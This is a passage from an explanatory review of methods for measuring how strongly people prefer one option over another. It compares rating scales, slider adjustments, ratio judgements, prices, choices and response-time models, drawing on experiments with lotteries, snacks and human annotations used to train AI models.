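More reliable formats can also take longer. *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)* describes a slider format in which people place several items on one line, so each answer gives both a rating and a comparison. It was more reliable than an ordinary rating scale, but the 1,749 participants took 920 seconds on average to complete it, compared with 461 for the ratings. In the same time, they could have answered twice as many rating questions, which would raise a reliability of 0.80 to 0.89 by the standard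 formula for lengthening a test. A slower format is worth the extra time only if it improves reliability by more than this.

All of these questionnaires are about how people see themselves. Someone who can say that "organised" describes her slightly better than "sociable" may still struggle to say how much she prefers one flat to another, especially if she has never had to choose between them.

### Moving an item until it matches

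Another way to measure strength of preference is to let people change one of the options. In a perceptual adjustment query, the method behind the bus and taxi question, a person moves a slider that alters an item and stops when it seems as good as a fixed reference, or when she first notices a difference. If she stops at a taxi fare of $18, that implies she would prefer the taxi at any lower fare and the bus if the taxi fare were any higher. A single adjustment replaces many comparisons, and she doesn't have to say what "much better" means.

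The answer is more precise when the item's value changes quickly. Suppose a person's judgement of the difference between taxi and bus has 5 points of noise. If each extra dollar makes the taxi 1 point worse, her stopping price varies by about $5. If each dollar makes it half a point worse, her stopping price varies by about $10. Xu and colleagues build this into their model, where the stopping point varies most when the item's value changes slowly.

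They tested the method on a related problem, learning which features make two things seem similar. In a simulation with 50 features and no noise, about 600 adjustments achieved the accuracy that took at least 1,000 comparisons or rankings, so an adjustment would be worthwhile if it took less than about 1.7 times as long as a comparison or ranking. Noise reduces this advantage because it biases the usual estimates, and collecting more answers doesn't shrink the bias. Xu and colleagues therefore repeat each question and average the answers before estimating. Their guarantee then requires about eight times as many answers to halve the error when noise is high, compared with four times as many when it is low.

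Some evidence now comes from people, though it is about faces and not preferences. Chen, Alagapan and Pananjady (2026), in *Toward individual-level calibration in affect recognition with perceptual adjustment queries*, asked 124 participants to move a slider through 100 frames of a changing facial expression until it looked just different from a reference face. The stopping points varied widely between people. The researchers then showed each person pairs of faces separated by that person's own stopping distance and asked whether the expressions were the same. After every four pairs, they also asked whether all four had been equally hard.

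People in the first group described 73% of these sets of four as equally hard, compared with 59% when everybody saw faces 11 frames apart. People in the second group described 63% as equally hard, compared with 53% when the distance was fitted to people's average sensitivity. Their average time to judge a pair also fell from 5.0 to 2.65 seconds.

But the personally adjusted pairs always came last, when people had had more practice, a problem Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Also, for four of the eight kinds of face, most people had stopped within five frames of the reference, so many adjusted pairs may have been equally easy because they looked practically identical. The researchers did not time the adjustments themselves or check whether people would stop at the same place again. The experiment shows that people differ in sensitivity, but it does not yet show that adjustments measure preference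 strength reliably.

### How many times better?

A more ambitious approach is to ask people how many times as valuable one option is as another. Ratios are appealing because "ten times as valuable" seems to mean the same thing to everyone, and because multiplying ratios lets us compare options that nobody has compared directly. They also make it easy to check whether a person's answers are consistent with each other.

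Nuño Sempere tried this in 2022 and described the results in the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Six researchers spent one to two hours each judging 15 documents, which ranged from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. They viewed two documents at a time in an app and entered how many times as valuable one was as the other.

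The six researchers put the documents in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how many times more valuable one was than another. Fin Moorhouse's answers made the best document about 10^5.1 (roughly 126,000) times as valuable as the worst, while Gavin Leech's made it 10^12.6 (about 4 trillion) times as valuable. The average was 10^7.6. Some of this disagreement could be miscalibration. If Leech stretches his ratios compared with Moorhouse, his "100 times" corresponds to Moorhouse's "6 times". They may also really disagree about the documents' value, and we can't separate the two explanations using their answers alone.

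Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin judged one document to be twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. These judgements imply that the first is 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but he said 33 times when he compared the two directly. Leech paid particular attention to consistency and mostly achieved it, yet two of his documents differed in value by a factor of 10 according to one set of his comparisons and 50,000 according to another.

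### Reconciling ratios that don't fit

Suppose a person says that A is 5 times as valuable as B, B is 4 times as valuable as C, and A is 10 times as valuable as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth 20 times as much as C, twice what she said. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log 5 + log 4 − log 10 = log 2.

If all three answers are equally noisy on this scale, least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly among them. Each answer moves by a third of log 2, so each ratio changes by a factor of 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26. The ratios become 5/1.26 ≈ 4.0, 4/1.26 ≈ 3.2 and 10 × 1.26 ≈ 12.6, and the first two now multiply to give the third.

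The discrepancy also gives a rough estimate of the noise. Independent errors in three answers produce a discrepancy √3 times as large as the typical error in one, so a factor of 2 suggests that each answer is typically off by a factor of about 1.5. The same reasoning gives a factor of 3.5 for Yagudin's four answers and about 70 for Leech's. Each estimate rests on only one discrepancy, and the last two discrepancies were striking enough for Sempere to mention, so they probably overstate the usual error.

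When errors are this large, the result depends on how the answers are averaged. Least squares puts Yagudin's first document at 62 times the value of the fourth. Sempere instead took the geometric mean of the ratios from different routes, which would give 115 if the only routes were the direct answer and the chain of three answers. This treats the two routes as equally reliable, even though the chain combines the errors of three answers.

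Both methods assume random errors, but people may be reluctant to say "1.3 times" and exaggerate small differences instead. If the person in the example doubles every ratio, her true ratios are 2.5, 2 and 5, which are consistent, since 2.5 × 2 = 5. A is then only 5 times as valuable as C, which is below 10, 20 and the 12.6 from least squares. Random errors would make the chain of answers too high about as often as too low, whereas exaggeration would usually make it too high. It was higher in both published examples, but two cases are too few to tell.

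### A bad instrument or unformed values?

These contradictions may mean that the researchers had fairly stable views about value but that ratios were a bad way to express them. The agreement about order supports this, as does the confusion some participants reported about what "value" meant, such as whether to count what would have happened if nobody had written the document. If so, clearer instructions should help, and so should repeated questions, because averaging would bring the answers closer to what each person thinks.

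The other reading is that the researchers had never formed a view about how many times better an important paper is than a forum comment, and made up an answer when the app required one. Sempere describes the exercise both as a way to reduce noise and as a possible case of "garbage in, garbage out". The enormous ranges fit this reading, since a person with no settled view could say 100 or 10,000 with equal conviction. Agreement about order doesn't count against it, because people can know that one document is better without having any idea of the ratio. The absence of circular preferences doesn't count against it either, because the app's sorting method made them impossible.

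Each reading can be true of some comparisons. A renter probably knows how much extra rent she would accept for a shorter commute, since she has faced such decisions before, but few people have had to trade forum comments for information theory. Wilde and colleagues had participants write down what they wanted from the robot before starting, to encourage consistent answers. This would help people whose values were still vague, but would do little for people who knew what they wanted and found the slider awkward.

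Sempere suggests letting people revise their ratios to make them more consistent before they discuss their reasons with one another. Revision gives people time to form a view, but it also makes consistency a weaker test. Someone who notices that 5 times 4 is 20 can change her 10 to a 20 without thinking any harder about A or C. Asking her again a few weeks later, without showing her the earlier answers, would be a better test. If her new ratios scatter around the old ones, the method is noisy and averaging will help. If they have all moved in the same direction, her scale or her values have changed, and an average of the two sets may not describe her view at either time.

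## Do ratings, prices and choices reveal the same preferences?

Asking the same question again can't reveal an error that a person makes every time. A renter who always names a sum £20 below what she would pay gives consistent but wrong answers. To detect such an error, a researcher has to measure the same preference in another way. Economists and consumer researchers have done this for decades, and their methods often give different results.

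### Why more answers reduce noise but not bias

Suppose the canal flat is worth £900 a month to the renter. When the letting agent asks her for a price, her answers are £20 too low on average, perhaps because she suspects that he will use them to set the rent, but they vary by only £5. Another method gives answers that are right on average but have a standard deviation of £40. If the agent averages n answers, the typical error is

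√(bias² + noise²/n).

| Answers averaged | Biased by £20, noise of £5 | Unbiased, noise of £40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20.6 | £40 |
| 4 | £20.2 | £20 |
| 25 | £20.0 | £8 |
| 100 | £20.0 | £4 |

The biased method is better for a single answer, but from the fourth answer onwards the noisy method is better, and it keeps improving.

If the renter understates the value of every flat by £20, the differences between the values stay correct, just as they do when every score shifts by the same amount. A bias that distorts these differences does more harm to a study of preference strength.

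Some biases come from the question itself. If a survey first asks whether a person would pay a particular amount, the sum she then names may depend on that amount. Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, studied this problem in questions about health by giving three groups different opening amounts.

### Choices and prices for lotteries

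*Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences* (Hey, Morone and Schmidt, 2007) estimated both kinds of error for four methods. Twenty-four people came to a laboratory on five different days to judge 56 lotteries with prizes of up to £40. They chose between the lotteries in each of 28 pairs three times. They also bid for each lottery (willingness to pay), named the lowest price at which they would sell it (willingness to accept), and stated its certainty equivalent, the sure sum they would find exactly as good.

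Participants had a financial reason to answer honestly, because one randomly selected question counted for real money. Certainty equivalents used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, in which the computer drew a random sum. Participants received that sum if it was at least as high as their stated value, and otherwise played the lottery. Misstating the value could therefore only leave them with the option they liked less.

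Hey and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's answers, assuming that people maximise expected utility and that each method has its own level of noise. They also corrected each kind of price with a straight line that converts stated values into true ones. The table gives average results for 22 people, leaving out two who calculated every lottery's expected value perfectly. The medians come from the individual estimates. A positive bias means people stated too little.

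| Method | Average noise | Median noise | Bias when people state £0 | Bias when people state £40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | £3.59 | £1.70 | assumed zero | assumed zero |
| Certainty equivalent | £3.78 | £3.36 | −£0.32 | −£1.37 |
| Willingness to accept | £4.04 | £3.74 | £3.03 | −£1.20 |
| Willingness to pay | £4.41 | £4.88 | £7.97 | £3.74 |

Choices were the least noisy, and this is clearer from the medians than from the averages. The average for choices leaves out one person whose choices looked almost random, but it still includes three others with more than £10 of noise. For 15 of the 22 people, choices were less noisy than certainty equivalents.

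The table understates how much better choices are than prices at showing which lottery someone prefers, because comparing two prices combines the noise in both. If one lottery is worth £3 more than another, the median participant would choose it about 96% of the time but price it higher only 72 to 78% of the time, depending on the kind of price.

Certainty equivalents seem almost unbiased on average because some people state too much and others too little, and these biases cancel out. When people state £0, the average bias is −£0.32, but the typical size of one person's bias is £4.30. A researcher could therefore use certainty equivalents to estimate a group's average, but they can mislead about an individual.

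The conclusion that choices are unbiased is less secure. Hey and colleagues tested for a bias in choices and found nothing significant, but the experiment has no measure of the lotteries' true values apart from people's answers. Their main reason for trusting choices is that people have little cause to misreport them. A bidder in an auction may think that a low bid is clever, but anyone who picks the worse of two lotteries risks getting it. They therefore recommend using choices when a researcher knows nothing else about the people being studied. The journal version, *Noise and bias in eliciting preferences* (Hey, Morone and Schmidt, 2009), is more cautious and advises using elicited preferences only in the context where people stated them.

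The best method may also depend on who is answering. In another experiment, economists measured the same people's attitude to risk with a coarse test and a fine one. In the coarse test, people picked one of six gambles. In the fine test, they made ten choices, each between two gambles. The fine test predicted behaviour better overall, but people answered it less consistently. For people with weak numerical skills, the coarse test predicted about as well and produced less noise. For people with stronger skills, the fine test's greater accuracy outweighed its noise. Everybody took the coarse test first, so the order may have affected the result.

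### How noise can turn into bias

Noise in people's answers can bias a measure of their preferences. Suppose a test consists of ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, and a person who is indifferent to risk should pick the safer one four times. Someone who guesses will pick it five times on average, and so will look slightly averse to risk. Averaging many guessers' answers doesn't remove this bias, because the average is also five.

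*Robust inference in risk elicitation tasks* warns that noise causes bias of this kind in most tests of risk attitude. When its experiment modelled differences in noise between people, cognitive ability was related to how noisy their answers were but not to how much risk they wanted. A study that ignored noise could easily have reported a link between intelligence and risk-taking. Belzil and Jagelka (2024), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, estimate that ignoring differences in effort distorts the median person's measured risk aversion by about 50% in the more complex of two popular tests.

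These findings weaken the case for treating choices as an unbiased standard. Even if individual choices are unbiased, an attitude inferred from a set of noisy choices can be wrong if the set of questions is lopsided.

### Preference reversal

The best-known disagreement between methods involves two bets, such as a 90% chance of $10 and a 30% chance of $30. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern, called preference reversal, in 1971. Some researchers concluded that people construct their preferences in response to each question instead of having stable ones.

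*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that noisy answers can make people seem to prefer one bet when choosing and another when pricing, even if their preferences are stable. For example, suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer the safer bet and 40 prefer the riskier one. When choosing, everybody makes a mistake 10% of the time, so 54 of the 60 and 4 of the 40 choose the safer bet, 58 in total. Pricing is harder for those who prefer the safer bet. They put the higher price on the bet they like less 40% of the time, while the others do so only 5% of the time, so 36 of the 60 and 2 of the 40 price the safer bet higher, 38 in total. Most people therefore choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, although nobody's preference has changed and each person is more likely to be right than wrong in both tasks.

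O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. In 70 to 80% of them, more people favoured the safer option when choosing than when pricing, as the older literature would suggest. But under the strictest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the newer ones were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. The test is lenient, because even under those assumptions, half of all possible combinations of percentages are compatible with stable preferences.

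The newer experiments collected choices and prices from the same people, which allowed a stricter test. O'Donoghue and colleagues divided these data into 84 groups and assumed that preferences and noise were normally distributed. They rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groups. Choices looked more cautious than prices in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure sum with a lottery that had two outcomes, and prices tended to be more cautious when the lottery had three. The rejections could also mean that preferences or noise are not normally distributed. Even so, the results give little support to a general rule that people are more cautious when they choose than when they set prices.

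Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, suggest why prices can be biased when choices are not. If someone finds two options hard to compare, her choice becomes noisy but isn't biased towards either. When she has to pick a price from a list, uncertainty moves her answer towards the middle of the list. Suppose the 90% chance of $10 is worth $8 to her and the 30% chance of $30 is worth $7. The safer bet is almost like cash, so she prices it correctly at $8. The riskier bet is harder to compare with cash. If her price for it moves a quarter of the way from $7 towards the middle of a list from $0 to $30, it becomes 7 + (15 − 7)/4 = $9. She then prices the riskier bet higher even though she prefers the safer one.

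This account implies that reversals should depend on the unit in which people state values. In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, classic reversals appeared when people valued lotteries in money, but disappeared in the aggregate when people stated each lottery's value as a chance of winning. The same happened with delayed payments when people stated values as lengths of time instead of sums of money, as the model had predicted. It would be hard to explain why changing the unit makes valuations agree with choices if people had no underlying preferences. But the result also means that prices are not a neutral measure of how strongly people prefer something, because some options are harder to convert into money than others.

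### Predicting which snack people will choose

Prices also performed poorly in a much simpler setting. In *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021) asked people to value snack foods from 0 to 4 and then make 200 or 300 choices between pairs of them. One group rated how much they would like to eat each food. Another group used the same scale but knew they might receive the higher-rated of two randomly drawn foods, which gave them a reason to rate carefully. A third group stated how many dollars they would pay, with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism as the incentive.

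| Method | Choices predicted correctly, laboratory (181 people) | Choices predicted correctly, online (206 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without incentive | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Rating with incentive | 76.1% | 73.2% |
| Willingness to pay | 71.8% | 71.3% |

Ratings clearly did better in the laboratory, but online the gap was only about 2 percentage points and barely significant. The incentive for careful ratings made no significant difference in either experiment. People who stated prices weren't careless, since they took about half a second longer per food than those who gave ratings without an incentive.

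Hascher and colleagues suspect that the prices were too close together. In the laboratory, one person's ratings typically varied by about 1.2 points around their average, while their prices varied by only about $0.67. If the noise doesn't shrink by the same proportion, compressed values are more likely to put two foods in the wrong order. When the researchers excluded pairs with values within 0.5 of each other, the gap between ratings without incentive and prices fell from 6.6 to 2.5 percentage points in the laboratory but didn't narrow online. The laboratory result fits their explanation, but some narrowing was to be expected, because the cut-off removes more pairs of prices than of ratings and the price pairs it keeps have unusually large differences.

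Prices may be compressed because most snacks are worth similar amounts. People who rate snacks from 0 to 4 can use the whole scale even if they would pay only a few cents more for their favourite than for the others. Ratings would then be better for predicting which snack someone will choose, while prices might be better for estimating how much the choice matters. A test that counts only correct predictions of choices couldn't detect this advantage of prices.

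### Why better options win more often in choices

Two methods can give different impressions of how popular an option is even when neither is biased. *Task Sensitivity and Noise* (Evangelidis, 2023) reports simulations and experiments in which a better option wins more often when people choose than when they rate. Choices usually respond more to differences in value, and ratings are sometimes noisier.

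For example, suppose everybody values the canal flat slightly more than the park flat. If the difference in value equals one standard deviation of the noise in a choice, 84% of people will choose the canal flat. If the noise in the difference between ratings has twice that standard deviation, only 69% will rate the canal flat higher. The extra noise brings the ratings closer to an even split, even though neither method is biased towards the park flat. Evangelidis found that the gap between the methods depends on how fine the rating scale is, what people are asked to rate, how large the difference in value is, and whether people see the options together or separately.

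In their abstract for *Do Discrete Choice Experiments and Rating Scales Elicit the Same Preference Judgments?*, Gronau, Bennett and colleagues (2023) report that their model explained both choices and ratings with one set of latent values. This supports the idea that both formats reflect a common preference. They also suggest that choices may be more sensitive.

A higher share of votes still doesn't measure how strong a preference is, because a more sensitive method can produce a large majority from a small preference that most people share. In later work with Overton and Vosgerau, Evangelidis found that people who hear that 90% prefer product A to product B wrongly infer that A is much better liked. Suppose people rate A one point higher than B on average on a scale from 0 to 10, and the standard deviation of this gap between people is 0.78 points. Then 90% prefer A, although its average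 advantage is only a tenth of the scale.

### Seeing the options together

People usually see options together when choosing between them, but often rate or price them one at a time. *Optimizing Choice Architectures* (Schneider, Deck and colleagues, 2018) separated the effect of the answer format from the effect of seeing all the options at once. In the main experiment, 120 students each faced sets of 16 lotteries that paid either $20 or nothing. The chance of winning ranged from 35% to 80%, but participants had to work it out by adding up the odds of the winning cards. Anyone who wants money should prefer the lottery with the highest chance of winning, so that was the right answer. The ratings were on a seven-point happiness scale and the prices were hypothetical.

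| Method | Best lottery selected | Average rank of selected lottery | Median time for the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from all 16 | 74.2% | 2.2 | 79 s |
| Happiness ratings, all shown together | 71.8% | 2.5 | 150 s |
| Prices, all shown together | 67.7% | 3.1 | 180 s |
| Happiness ratings, one at a time | 58.5% | 3.2 | 135 s |
| Prices, one at a time | 52.3% | 3.8 | 161 s |

Choices did better than ratings, and ratings did better than prices, but most of these differences were small. With all the lotteries shown together, the only significant difference in average rank was between choices and prices. Showing the lotteries together instead of separately significantly raised the share of best selections, by 13 percentage points for ratings and 15 for prices. Much of the apparent advantage of choices over separate ratings may therefore come from seeing the alternatives together rather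 than from choosing instead of rating.

The choice was also the fastest method, but it gave no information about the other 15 lotteries. Ratings and prices can show the whole order, though people don't always use them that way. When Schneider and colleagues showed all the lotteries together, 14 of the 120 participants gave the best one a high price and all the others the same lower price. This saved effort and was enough to select the winner, but it didn't show how the other lotteries differed. Prices that people gave one at a time followed the lotteries' expected values more closely. Showing options together can improve the selection while making the numbers less useful for measuring strength of preference.

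People may also pay attention to different things when they see options together. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared scores that annotators gave to single AI responses with scores they gave to pairs. The two sets of scores implied inconsistent preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons. Agreement was very poor, since random answers would disagree about 67% of the time if ties count as a separate outcome. The paper suggests that annotators considered different qualities in the two settings.

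Ranking may suit some judgements better than others. In *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment*, Pham, Faraji-Rad and colleagues (2015) propose that feelings are more useful for ranking things than for giving them absolute values. They had 92 people rank and rate six photographed faces. Of those judging attractiveness, 59.5% thought ranking suited the task better, compared with 36.4% of those judging intelligence. In another experiment, 99 students judged pictures of pastries. The smell of fresh pastries raised their confidence in their rankings from 4.97 to 5.75 out of 7, but didn't significantly change their confidence in their ratings.

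These results concern what feels natural rather than what is accurate. A renter who can smell coffee in the kitchen may feel surer of her ranking and still regret it later. But if Pham and colleagues are right, asking for numbers is most awkward for preferences that depend most on feeling, such as those for food, art or a home.

### Which answer counts as the truth?

Researchers need a benchmark to judge whether a method is biased, and many studies use later choices. This makes sense for a shop that wants to know what customers will buy, and O'Donoghue and colleagues note that some economists treat choices as the "gold standard". But this benchmark favours methods that resemble the later choice. If attractive packaging influences people whenever they see two snacks side by side, an early comparison will predict a later one partly because the packaging biases both.

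This objection has less force under the revealed-preference approach, which treats preferences simply as a way of organising observed and predicted choices, so there is no hidden preference that choices could fail to reflect. Alós-Ferrer and Granic describe this approach in *Does choice change preferences?*, but they also investigate whether choosing an option makes people like it more. If it does, asking for an early choice would change the later choices meant to test the early one.

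Satisfaction is closer to what the renter cares about. The agent could ask her after a year how happy she is with the canal flat. But her answer would be another rating, with the usual noise and miscalibration, and she can't report how happy she would have been in the park flat. Satisfaction is therefore a better test of whether a recommendation worked than of how strongly she preferred one flat to the other.

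Researchers can also judge a method by whether it gives consistent answers, but a method with a constant bias will do so too. They can instead use a task with a right answer, as Schneider and colleagues did with their lotteries. This avoids disputes about which answer counts as correct, but such a task partly measures how well people calculate with odds, and a method that helps them with arithmetic may not help them decide where to live.

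Finally, people may have no single preference to measure if they make up some answers on the spot, as the researchers who valued documents by ratio may have done. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises this possibility for the human judgements used to train AI models. It counts two scores from an annotator as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points on similar material, and finds such inconsistency routine. But noise alone could produce much of this. If a person with a stable opinion gives scores with 10 points of noise, two of her scores will differ by at least 15 points about 29% of the time. With 20 points of noise, they will do so about 60% of the time.

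If the renter's repeated choices and repeated prices each settle around a stable average, but the two averages imply different preferences, noise isn't the cause. She may be responding to something different in each question. The agent should then use the method closest to the decision he has to make. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting choices and prices from the same people, because researchers can rarely tell from group percentages whether anyone's preferences have changed.

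## Can strength be inferred from response times and repeated choices?

Scores, prices and graded comparisons all require people to express how strong their preferences are. A researcher can instead ask only which option is better and infer the strength from how people choose. A renter who strongly prefers the canal flat should choose it quickly and nearly every time.

### What repeated choices reveal

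When people judge which of two lines is longer, they do little better than chance if the lines are almost equal. They make fewer mistakes as the difference grows, but there is no sharp point beyond which they are always right. Preferences follow the same pattern. In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people small bets with different prizes, repeating each bet many times. The share of bets people accepted rose gradually with the prize.

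Because the change is gradual, a researcher can convert choice frequencies into preference strengths. Suppose a renter picks the canal flat over the park flat 76% of the time and over a fourth flat 92% of the time. In the Thurstone model, the second preference is about twice as strong as the first.

However, choice frequencies provide little information about strength of preference when people almost always choose the same option. A renter who would choose the canal flat 98% of the time and one who would choose it 99.8% of the time will probably both choose it in every one of 20 trials.

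When a person answers each question only once, as is typical in the large datasets that companies use to train AI models, there is no frequency to measure. If a researcher fits a separate value to each option, the best-fitting gap is infinite, as it is whenever every answer favours the same option. In practice, models avoid this by learning from similar pairs. If renters choose the flat with a water view in 80% of many different pairs, that percentage works like a frequency for the view. Single choices can therefore provide some indirect information about strength. In simulations, *ResponseRank* found that the gaps estimated by a Bradley–Terry model trained on single choices had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true gaps.

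### How the drift-diffusion model links choice and time

Response times might fill this gap, because people tend to take longer over close decisions. The standard explanation is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. As the renter thinks about two flats, noisy evidence accumulates and drifts towards the better one at an average rate v, which represents the strength of her preference. She chooses the canal flat when the evidence reaches a threshold at +a, and the park flat when it reaches −a. The value of a is larger for a more cautious person.

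Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas for a version in which the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time:

- probability of choosing the better option: 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))
- mean time: (a/v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. If v is zero, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a noise scale of 1/(2a), so the drift-diffusion model makes the same predictions about choices and also predicts response time.

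If a researcher records each choice as +1 or −1, the mean choice is tanh(av). Dividing it by the mean time cancels the tanh:

mean choice / mean time = v/a.

This ratio keeps growing in proportion to the strength of preference even when nearly all the choices are the same.

We can also calculate how much information the response time adds. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) derive the joint probability of a choice z and a time t, which depends on v only through the factor e^(azv − v²t/2). The second derivative of its logarithm with respect to v is −t, so the Fisher information about v in a timed choice equals the mean response time. For an untimed choice, the Fisher information is 4a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the better option. The table gives the results for a = 1.

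| Strength (v) | Better option chosen | Mean time | Untimed choices that match one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Raising v from 2 to 3 hardly changes the choices but cuts the mean response time by almost a third. Response times are therefore most useful for lopsided pairs, where plain comparisons do worst, and they add nothing at an exact tie. Each minute of deciding also gives the same amount of information about v, whether the pair is close or lopsided.

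These figures assume that the researcher knows the threshold. Suppose two renters both choose the canal flat 98.2% of the time, but one has a threshold of 1 and a strength of 2, while the other has a threshold of 2 and a strength of 1. The second renter takes four times as long on average. With enough answers from each renter, the researcher can work out both threshold and strength, because the choices give their product, a × v, and the ratio gives v/a.

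One answer per person isn't enough to infer strength of preference. A renter with no preference and a low threshold of 0.69 takes 0.48 time units on average, the same as the renter with a strength of 2 and a threshold of 1. A quick answer can therefore come from a strong preference or from carelessness. Individual times also vary a lot. At a strength of 2, their standard deviation is 0.32, about twice the difference between the mean times at strengths of 2 and 3.

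### Do response times reveal strength in real people?

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested whether response times can distinguish people who make the same choice. In one experiment, 61 people first decided whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent, since 12/7.5 = 1.6. Forty-four people refused the bet. Those who refused faster should be further from indifference and so dislike losses more, which can't be inferred from their choices alone.

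The researchers compared the order of the response times with each person's aversion to losses, estimated from all 30 of that person's choices. The rank correlation was 0.43 among those who refused. Among the 17 who accepted, it was 0.41, which was not statistically significant in such a small group.

In experiments about risk, waiting for money and sharing money with a stranger, they then took questions that most people answered the same way and analysed only the people who gave that answer. The correlation between these people's response times and their choice-based preferences ranged from 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the experiment and on how many questions the researchers included. Each analysis used only 19 to 26 people, so the individual correlations are uncertain. Still, response times clearly contained information that the choices on those questions did not.

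Response times can reveal a preference even when the researcher doesn't know what people chose. Suppose the agent asks the renter whether she would take the canal flat over the park flat at various extra rents. If she hesitates longest at around £60 a month, the canal flat is probably worth about £60 a month more to her. Konovalov and Krajbich took the slowest 10% of each person's decisions, calculated the preference that would make the person indifferent in each one, then averaged the results. These averages correlated with estimates from choices at 0.44 to 0.71.

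This simple method did better than a drift-diffusion model fitted to all the response times with a common threshold. The model's estimates gave correlations of 0.36 to 0.57. One reason may be that people sometimes answer quickly however strong or weak their preference is, while they answer very slowly almost only when they are close to indifferent.

Slow choices were also less stable. In the risk experiment, choices that people later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for choices that they repeated. For decisions about waiting for money, the times were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. A researcher who can't repeat every question could therefore repeat the ones that people answered slowly.

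These results come from decisions about simple sums of money that took about one to three seconds on average. Konovalov and Krajbich warn that the results may not extend to slower, more complex decisions. A long response time may sometimes mean that a person has reasoned carefully and is sure of the answer.

### One answer each from many people

In a survey, each person usually answers a question once, and the researcher wants to know what the group prefers. Suppose 60 renters prefer the canal flat with a strength of 1 and 40 prefer the park flat with a strength of 3. If they all have a threshold of 1, about 53% of the answers will favour the canal flat. But the average strength is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which favours the park flat. The response times provide a clue, because answers for the park flat take 0.40 time units on average, compared with 0.76 for the canal flat.

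Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed in 2021 how response times can help infer a person's preference when they make the same choice repeatedly. If the noise is lopsided, the option chosen most often may not be the one with the higher average value. Their method identifies cases in which choices and response times together reveal the preferred option, without assuming a particular shape for the noise.

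Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, extended this approach to groups in which each person answers once. They assume that differences in time mainly reflect differences in strength, but they don't assume the drift-diffusion formulas. To see why this can be enough, suppose stronger preferences always produce faster answers. Sorting the renters from fastest to slowest then also sorts them from strongest preference to weakest. If answers for the park flat outnumber answers for the canal flat among the fastest 10%, the fastest 20% and so on up to the whole group, the average preference must favour the park flat.

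In the example with 60 and 40 renters, most of the fast answers favour the park flat, but most answers overall favour the canal flat. Without knowing exactly how response time depends on strength of preference, the agent can't tell which flat the group prefers on average. But he can see from the times that the 53% majority isn't enough to answer that question.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani first tested their method on questions with a known answer, such as which of two lines is longer, and it gave the expected results. They then surveyed a representative sample of the British population about topics such as inequality, gender discrimination and the environment. For almost 40% of the questions, the method contradicted a statistically significant result based on the answers alone. The researchers suspect that some people gave the socially acceptable answer instead of their own. For example, a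 woman who opposes gender quotas may feel obliged to say she supports them.

The contradictions don't show which method was right, because nobody knows the true preferences on these topics. Groups may also differ in speed for reasons other than strength of preference. Some questions compared younger and older people, and age affects response times. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani left the times uncorrected to keep the demonstration simple, but they advise researchers to correct for such differences. Averaging strengths across people also assumes that one person's unit of strength equals another's.

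### Estimating values from choices and times

If each pair of options appears only once, a researcher can't calculate the pair's mean response time. She has to predict it from the options' features, and errors in the prediction can distort the estimated values. Sawarni and colleagues designed a method that is much less sensitive to such errors. Roughly, if the predicted times and the initial value estimates are both off by 10%, the final estimates are off by only about 1%.

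Sawarni and colleagues also proved that the advantage of timed choices over untimed ones grows quickly with the size of the value differences, as in the table above. Their work builds on a 2024 method by Shen Li and colleagues, in which a system picks its own questions and learns from both choices and response times. That method needed fewer answers than learning from choices alone, but it assumes that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. Sawarni and colleagues' method also works with neural networks and with questions that the system didn't choose.

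However, all the response times in Sawarni and colleagues' experiments are simulated. Even in their test on a public dataset of AI-generated images, a computer model provided the values and the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and times. The tests show that the method works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan used response times from real people. They looked for values that bring the predicted v/a as close as possible to the mean choice divided by the mean time. They proved that this ratio stays the same if a person starts some decisions already leaning towards one option, provided the leanings average zero. Each of the 100 people made about 141 choices between a smaller sum immediately and $10 later. The researchers fitted a model to each person's first 100 choices and used it to predict the remaining 40 or so.

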